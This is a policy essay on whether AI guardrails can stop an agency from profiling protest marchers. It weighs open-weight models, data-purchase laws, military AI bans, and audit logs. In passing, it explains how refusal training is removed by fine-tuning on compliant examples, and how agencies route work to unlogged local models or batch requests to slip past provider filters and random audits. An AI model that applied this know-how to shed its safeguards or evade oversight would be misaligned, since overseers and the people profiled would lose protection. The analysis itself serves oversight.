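Moving the work into software also weakens Barak's argument from volume, because the provider has fewer requests to check. If each prohibited request independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being flagged, an agency that needs only 30 requests to write and debug its program has about a 3 percent chance of triggering a flag, no matter how many people the program later profiles.

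The program would need repairs whenever the broker changed its file format, and it could not infer that someone who posted about sore feet and a lost placard had been at the march. A guarded model would help with both problems, but the agency doesn't need one, because its programmers can make the repairs and the program can send the posts to an open-weight model.

### Models on the agency's own machines

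When an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer receives no requests, keeps no logs and has no account to close. The only remaining restrictions are the license and any refusal training the developer did before release.

Many licenses do not restrict use at all. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2 percent came with a usage policy, and 61.4 percent had permissive licenses, which grant broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model. The first figure excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, because neither the models' documentation nor their licenses mention it. Even when a policy is legally binding, the developer often has no practical way to detect violations.

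Refusal training is also easy to remove. A user can collect examples of a model complying with requests it would normally refuse, then train the model further on them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to make models resist such tampering consistently failed within several hundred training steps, each a slight adjustment to the model's weights. The paper's own experiments ran about 10,000 steps in 17 hours on two high-end chips, using models with 6.9 billion weights. At that speed, several hundred steps would take about an hour. Larger models need more hardware, but an intelligence agency can afford it.

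Some users can skip this work because people share their modified models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, made for all kinds of purposes. The agency might not need a modified model, since GLM 5.2 almost never resisted in Hall's tests when the harm emerged gradually.

These models are not far behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports larger gaps in some fields, including six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for a visual test that involves assembling furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis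 finds* (2026) reports that AISI estimated the gap for hacking at four to seven months. None of these tests measures how well a model can profile people, but reading and summarizing posts is much easier than finding new software vulnerabilities.

### How states use open-weight models

The clearest documented case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had later gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. Heal Security identifies some of these models as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 (which detects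 objects in images), and lists monitoring and profiling among their uses.

ChatGPT's refusal therefore did not prevent the campaign, though OpenAI cannot tell whether the refusal delayed it. The operation had its own models, but the user still wanted ChatGPT for editing. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a similar division of labor, in which state-linked groups typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out their plans with other models. A guarded model was evidently still useful to these groups, if only for better writing and planning.

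China's military and police are also adopting open-weight models directly. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of military procurement documents from the previous six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek. That is a small number, since the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Police forces are adding DeepSeek to video surveillance systems that analyze faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. But most police applications are still pilots, and officers mainly use the model to draft documents.

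Procurement records are also better evidence of what an agency wants than of what it has. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products had been built, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post.

American agencies have the same option. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) reports that the military and its contractors are strongly interested in models they can customize and run offline. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon relies on cloud deployment to keep the company's filters in place, but anyone can download OpenAI's open-weight models and run them without those filters. These models are less capable than the ones OpenAI sells, but they are probably good enough to extract names and dates from posts.

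### Removing knowledge from training data

Because users can undo refusal training, some developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on biology. They checked every training document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged the roughly 8 percent that contained enough of them to need further review. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the final stage of training and approved some of them.

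The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered data. When these models had to judge each possible answer to a biology question separately, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore the filtered knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times as much retraining as earlier defenses had withstood.

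The study used small models and multiple-choice questions, and a determined attacker could train for longer than 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training material would be harder. The public dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. So for biology, filtering could give even an open-weight model some lasting protection.

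The study did not cover surveillance, and its method would probably not work for it. Detailed knowledge of how to modify a virus comes from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Surveillance uses general skills, such as reading messages, comparing names and summarizing pages, which a model learns from nearly everything it is trained on. A developer that removed enough text to remove these skills would no longer have a useful language model.

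In another of the study's experiments, the filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. In the protest project, the agency would always supply the facts this way. The marchers' posts and locations are in the files the model receives, so it does not need to have learned anything about them during training.

Filtering is also unlikely to produce a model that is unwilling to profile people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to attack. A developer could perhaps filter out technical material on breaking into phone networks. That might hinder an agency that wanted to intercept the marchers' calls, but not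 one that had bought their location records.

### Systems built to track people

Much surveillance does not involve a general-purpose model. License-plate readers photograph passing cars, convert each plate to text and store it with the time and place. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) describes local police departments across the United States using Flock cameras to do this. If the streets around the march had these cameras, the agency could get a list of cars that arrived beforehand and left afterwards.

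Face recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of numbers and searches a database for similar sets. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers had an app, Mobile Fortify, for identifying people by pointing a phone at them. Similar software could identify people in video of the march even if they had left their phones at home and never posted about it.

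Record-linking platforms combine the results with other data. ICE uses one called ELITE, made by the software company Palantir. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) summarizes internal ICE documents that 404 Media reviewed. According to the documents, ELITE can map potential deportation targets, produce a dossier on each person and score how likely their listed address is to be current. It draws on government databases, data brokers and the open internet. Ordinary software can calculate an address score by checking how many sources list the address and how recently.

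The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, describes ELITE more modestly as a tool that produces "normalized address data" and should not be the main basis for legally significant decisions. According to press reports and officers' sworn testimony, ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas, where it expects many people to have some connection to immigration. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues stress that the public knows little about the system's accuracy, its exact data sources and the role of human review.

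The agency itself sets most of the restrictions on a system like this. Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE let new employees use ELITE before they passed their background checks. Even a perfect filter at OpenAI would not have prevented this, because the employees were not sending requests to OpenAI.

With plate readers, face recognition and a linking platform, the agency could identify many of the marchers and find out where they live. It would learn much less about what they think, who persuaded them to come or which pseudonymous accounts are theirs. A general-purpose model would add the most here, because answering those questions requires reading large amounts of informal text.

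### Whether closing one route still helps

Defenders of guardrails can accept all this and still argue that a refusal is worthwhile. An agency that loses the best model has to find a replacement, adapt its software and catch more mistakes by hand, and some projects may not be worth the extra money and time. The best models may also matter most for combining messy data about large numbers of people, which distinguishes AI-assisted surveillance from older kinds.

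Lermen and colleagues provide the best available evidence on that last point. They tested methods of linking LinkedIn profiles to anonymized forum accounts, varying how much of the work a reasoning model did. The table uses their measured rates to show how many of every 1,000 people each method would link correctly, depending on what share of its proposed matches must be right.

| Method | Linked when 90% of matches must be right | Linked when 99% must be right |
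|---|---|---|
| Older technique without language models | 1 | 1 |
| Search by similarity alone | 263 | 44 |
| Search, then a reasoning model at low effort | 550 | 360 |
| Search, then a reasoning model at high effort | 542 | 451 |

Adding the reasoning model roughly doubles the number of people the agency finds if it can tolerate one wrong match in ten, and increases it about tenfold if it can tolerate only one in a hundred. Extra reasoning effort makes no real difference at the looser standard but finds a quarter more people at the stricter one. A better model therefore seems most valuable to an agency that wants to avoid accusing the wrong person. An agency that cares less about such mistakes would lose less by using a worse model, but it would have more innocent people in its files.

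The reasoning model also became more useful as the number of accounts grew. When 90 percent of matches had to be correct, search alone linked 47.6 percent of people among 1,000 candidate accounts and 26.6 percent among 89,000. Adding the reasoning model raised those figures to 68.3 and 55.2 percent. Lermen and colleagues project that at 100 million accounts, the full method would still link about 27 percent of people and search alone would link nobody. That is a very long extrapolation, but it supports the defenders' claim that good models matter most at scale.

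The agency may not need a guarded model. The study used only closed models, so it doesn't show how an open-weight model would have performed. The strongest model it tested was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, they probably reached GPT-5.2's general level by the middle of 2026. Losing access to GPT-5.2 might therefore have delayed the agency by about half a year.

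Switching suppliers can take a similar amount of time. The Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified AI work off Anthropic, even though other companies were eager to replace it. Nobody appears to have measured the cost of running a surveillance program on a weaker model, so the argument about expense rests mostly on plausible reasoning. The Chinese campaign suggests that well-funded organizations will pay that cost, since it already employed hundreds of people.

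If guardrails drive such users away entirely, the provider also loses the chance to see what they are doing. OpenAI learned about the Chinese operation because a member of the operation kept returning to ChatGPT to edit reports. If that person had used a local model for everything, OpenAI would not have seen those reports.

Delay helps more against some threats than others. If a guardrail keeps a new hacking technique from attackers for six months, software companies can use that time to fix the vulnerabilities it exploits. The marchers have no similar fix, because they cannot take back their posts or change where their phones were on June 14. A court challenge or an election might stop the project within those six months, but if neither does, the agency can keep the records and wait for a better model.

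## Controls on data, audits and law

A law against buying the marchers' phone records would apply whichever model the agency used, as would rules about who may search its databases and audits of those searches. The people who enforce these controls can ask where the data came from, whom the agency is looking for, why, and on what authority. A model provider seldom learns these facts.

### Limits on buying and combining data

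Whether a limit on purchases applies depends on where an agency got the data, which is fairly easy to establish because brokers issue invoices. Under the usual proposal, if an agency would need a court order to demand records from a phone company, it would also need one to buy them. The House of Representatives passed a bill along these lines, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but it did not become law.

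Such a rule would stop the protest project before the agency matched any names to phones. An officer would have to persuade a judge that there was good reason to follow these particular people, and going on a march is not evidence of a crime. The agency would still have the public posts, and it might find some home addresses in government databases. It could also try to get around the rule by buying a finished list of names from a contractor or by asking for the location records from a police force that the rule did not cover. The rule would therefore have to cover data sharing and products made from the data, as well as the raw data itself.

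In 2026, the argument over purchases became part of a larger one over Section 702, the law that lets the NSA intercept foreigners' communications overseas. Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, describes a standoff in April, when lawmakers from both parties insisted that the FBI be required to get a warrant to access information collected under the law. Congress could not agree, and the law lapsed on June 12, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

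Ball (2026) reports in *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* that by early December, the White House and Republican leaders wanted to add a renewal of Section 702 to a large year-end package that opponents could hardly stop. The program's last court approvals expire by March 2027, which gives reformers unusual bargaining power until a renewal passes. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice told Ball that even a six-month extension could keep the surveillance going for 18 months, because each approval lasts a year. Renewing Section 702 would not itself authorize anyone to buy location records. But congressional leaders rarely allow votes on surveillance reform unless a law is about to expire, so a renewal without new limits would probably also delay a rule on such purchases.

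Other rules would apply after a purchase. An intelligence bill for fiscal 2026, reported in the U.S. House of Representatives, included sections on overseeing purchases, auditing the spending on them and purging commercial data that agencies had incidentally collected about Americans. If the agency bought every phone record on the route to look for two foreign operatives, a rule requiring it to promptly delete the other marchers' records would prevent an analyst from looking up an organizer in them a year later.

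Emil Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted to keep the military out of public databases also applies to these limits. Foreign governments and private companies can buy the same records. An agency investigating a bombing may also need to know which phones were near the explosion before it has a suspect to name to a judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) calls for closing the loopholes for warrantless surveillance while preserving investigative uses. One compromise would let an agency search for phones near a known crime but require a judge's approval before it identified their owners. That would help the bombing investigation and still obstruct the protest project. It would not satisfy an agency that wants to look for threats nobody has reported yet, and the two sides disagree about how much risk to accept in that case.

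### Limits on what the military may do with AI

If the agency belongs to the Department of Defense, Congress could also restrict what it does with AI, wherever the data came from. Such a rule would most likely go in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027 on December 8, and Congress had not passed it as of December 9.

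The committee's own June draft contained a surveillance ban. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it as covering the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The protest project is profiling, so the agency could not avoid the ban by saying that the broker had done the tracking. The ban would also protect the foreign student whom OpenAI's contract clauses leave out, because it covers all "individuals in the United States". Taken literally, though, it would stop military police from using AI to find a deserter, so its effect would depend heavily on its exceptions. The ban will bind the department only if it is in the version that becomes law.

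The draft largely followed a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit using military AI "for mass surveillance of persons inside the United States". The agency could argue that two hundred profiles were too few to count as "mass" surveillance.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's text as less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, as summarized in Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would restrict domestic monitoring with military AI unless the department had an individualized legal basis. This test suits the protest project best because the agency would need a reason for each marcher it profiled, and a general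 suspicion that foreigners had funded the march would no longer be enough.

An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) relied on existing law instead. It would deny the department funds for AI used in domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would violate the Privacy Act or the department's own privacy directive. The warrant test would achieve little here, since agencies maintain that they can buy location records without one. The Privacy Act is more promising because it generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, including by marching in a protest. But it exempts authorized law enforcement, and an agency might invoke that exception by describing the project as a search for a violent group. The amendment also refers to the privacy directive as it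 stands on the date of enactment, so the department could not loosen the restriction by rewriting the directive.

The department's lawyers would be the first to interpret any of these rules, and they might do so in a secret opinion. Congress can reduce their discretion with precise wording, but it often doesn't. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the fiscal 2026 act requires intelligence agencies to evaluate their AI but gives little guidance on how, and lists no prohibited uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find similar gaps in the same act's rules for assessing the military's AI models. The rules don't define key terms, and the department has until January 2028 to finish the first assessments. The requirement covers systems with at least 500 users a year within the department, so a profiling tool used by forty analysts might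 not be covered.

A statute on military AI would not apply to the FBI or ICE. But a president cannot withdraw a statute as easily as a policy. In June, President Trump replaced a Biden-era directive on national security AI that had centered on civil rights and privacy safeguards.

### Access rules and logs inside the agency

Enforcing a ban requires finding out what the agency did with its data. Access rules help by making analysts state their purpose and target before they search. An analyst might have to give a case number and a reason, and get a supervisor's approval, before opening location records. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has rules of this kind. Agencies may search the collected communications for an American's name only to find foreign intelligence, and only if they reasonably expect to find some. Auditors review the searches.

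An administrator who can edit the log of these searches can hide an abuse. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. For each entry, software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes, from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone with full control of the log could recompute all these hashes, so the agency must regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control. The outsider can later check whether the log still produces the same hash. They don't need to read the entries until an audit begins, so the agency can keep its targets secret in the meantime.

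The hash does not show that an entry was true when the analyst wrote it. An analyst could give a false reason, or copy the phone records to a computer that keeps no log. But entering a false reason is riskier when an auditor can compare it with the case file, and copying a large number of records leaves other traces.

The rules for Section 702 apply when someone searches for a particular American. Goitein warns that if an AI model analyzed the whole collection, the government could argue that it had not searched for anyone in particular. The agency could likewise have a model summarize the data on everyone on the route without entering a name. To be useful, access rules would have to cover both the data a model processes and its output. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic. A similar record for each profile,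 listing the datasets and instructions used to create it, would let an auditor trace a marcher's home address back to the broker.

### Who checks the logs

An auditor can read a random sample of searches and ask the analysts to justify them. The chance of finding at least one prohibited search follows roughly the same formula as the chance of at least one flag on an account, with the share of prohibited searches replacing the flag rate.

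If analysts make 20,000 searches in a month, 200 of them for marchers, an auditor who reads 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 200. An agency might reuse a wording that gets past a filter, but the wording does not affect which searches a random audit selects. However, if a model profiled all 200 marchers in response to one instruction, the log might contain one relevant entry instead of 200, and the same audit would have only a 1.5 percent chance of including it.

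Inspectors general are well placed to do this work because they have clearances and staff inside the departments they oversee, and they report to Congress as well as to the department's head. But they can generally only recommend changes, and a president can remove them. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the one at the Department of Defense.

Courts can issue binding orders, but they usually see less of an agency's work. The court that oversees Section 702 approves a program's rules, not each target. Ordinary courts can act only when someone sues, and people rarely learn that an agency has searched for them. In an article among Techdirt's *Section 702* stories, Josh Richman of EFF writes that EFF has spent years trying to find out how investigators and prosecutors use the collected data. Even a marcher who won a lawsuit might wait years for the ruling. A judge could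 then order the agency to delete the profile, but could not undo an arrest or make up for protests that people had been too frightened to attend.

Congress could also give cleared outsiders, such as privacy lawyers or independent engineers, access to the logs. Their careers would depend less on the agency than those of its own staff, although the government could still revoke their clearances. Insiders can also provide evidence by reporting abuse. In its June draft, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for reviews of the department's nondisclosure agreements and whistleblower protections. It also asked for a briefing on the department's evaluation of real-time audit capabilities, which might let an auditor intervene before anyone used the profiles.

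### The controls applied to the protest project

| Control | Fact it supplies | Who applies it | Step it could stop | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order for purchases | Source of the data | Judges | Matching names to phones | A contractor or another agency supplies the data |
| Purge rule | Whose data the agency still holds | Agency staff, checked by auditors | Looking up an organizer later | The agency delays or claims an exception |
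| Ban on profiling with military AI | Target and authority | Department lawyers, Congress and courts | Writing profiles with a model | Lawyers read it narrowly, or a civilian agency does the work |
| Access rules and logs | Purpose and target | Supervisors and database managers | Opening the location records | An analyst gives a false reason or uses an unlogged copy |
| Independent audit | Any of these facts, by questioning staff | Inspectors general or cleared outsiders | Using the profiles, or repeating the project | The audit comes too late, or officials ignore it |

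The purchase rule looks the most valuable of these for the marchers. It would apply before any profile existed, and a judge would not have to rely on the agency's account of where the data came from. The ban on profiling with AI would cover more, since it could also stop a model from extracting names from public posts, but analysts could still do that by hand.

### How guardrails can support these controls

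A guardrail could check for an approved case number before the model opened a location file. Access would then depend on a record that someone other than the analyst had created. A court or an independent official would have to issue the approvals, because if the analyst's supervisor issued them, the guardrail would enforce the agency's own view of its authority.

Filters that are too inaccurate to block requests can still help auditors choose what to read. In the invented figures used earlier for guardrails, one filter caught 40 percent of prohibited requests and wrongly flagged 10 percent of permitted ones. Applied to the 20,000 searches, it would flag 80 of the 200 for marchers and 1,980 others. An auditor who sampled only flagged searches would need to read about 76, instead of 300, for the same 95 percent chance of finding a prohibited one. The false flags would take some of the auditor's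 time but would not interrupt anyone's work. Auditors should still sample some unflagged searches, in case the agency has found wording that the filter misses.

An inspector general with the right clearance could use risk scores like those from Claude Gov's monitor in the same way, without sending any classified requests to the company.

Refusals would be most useful against casual misuse, such as an employee asking a model to find out where a former partner lives. Many people would give up after a refusal. If the employee reworded the request instead, the log would contain both attempts, and an auditor would have good reason to ask about the second.

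The agency could avoid all of this by moving the work to an open-weight model on a computer without logs. A provider can't prevent that, but Congress could require the agency to apply the same access rules and logging system to every model that reads personal data. An analyst who used an unlogged model would then be breaking the law even if the model never refused a request.
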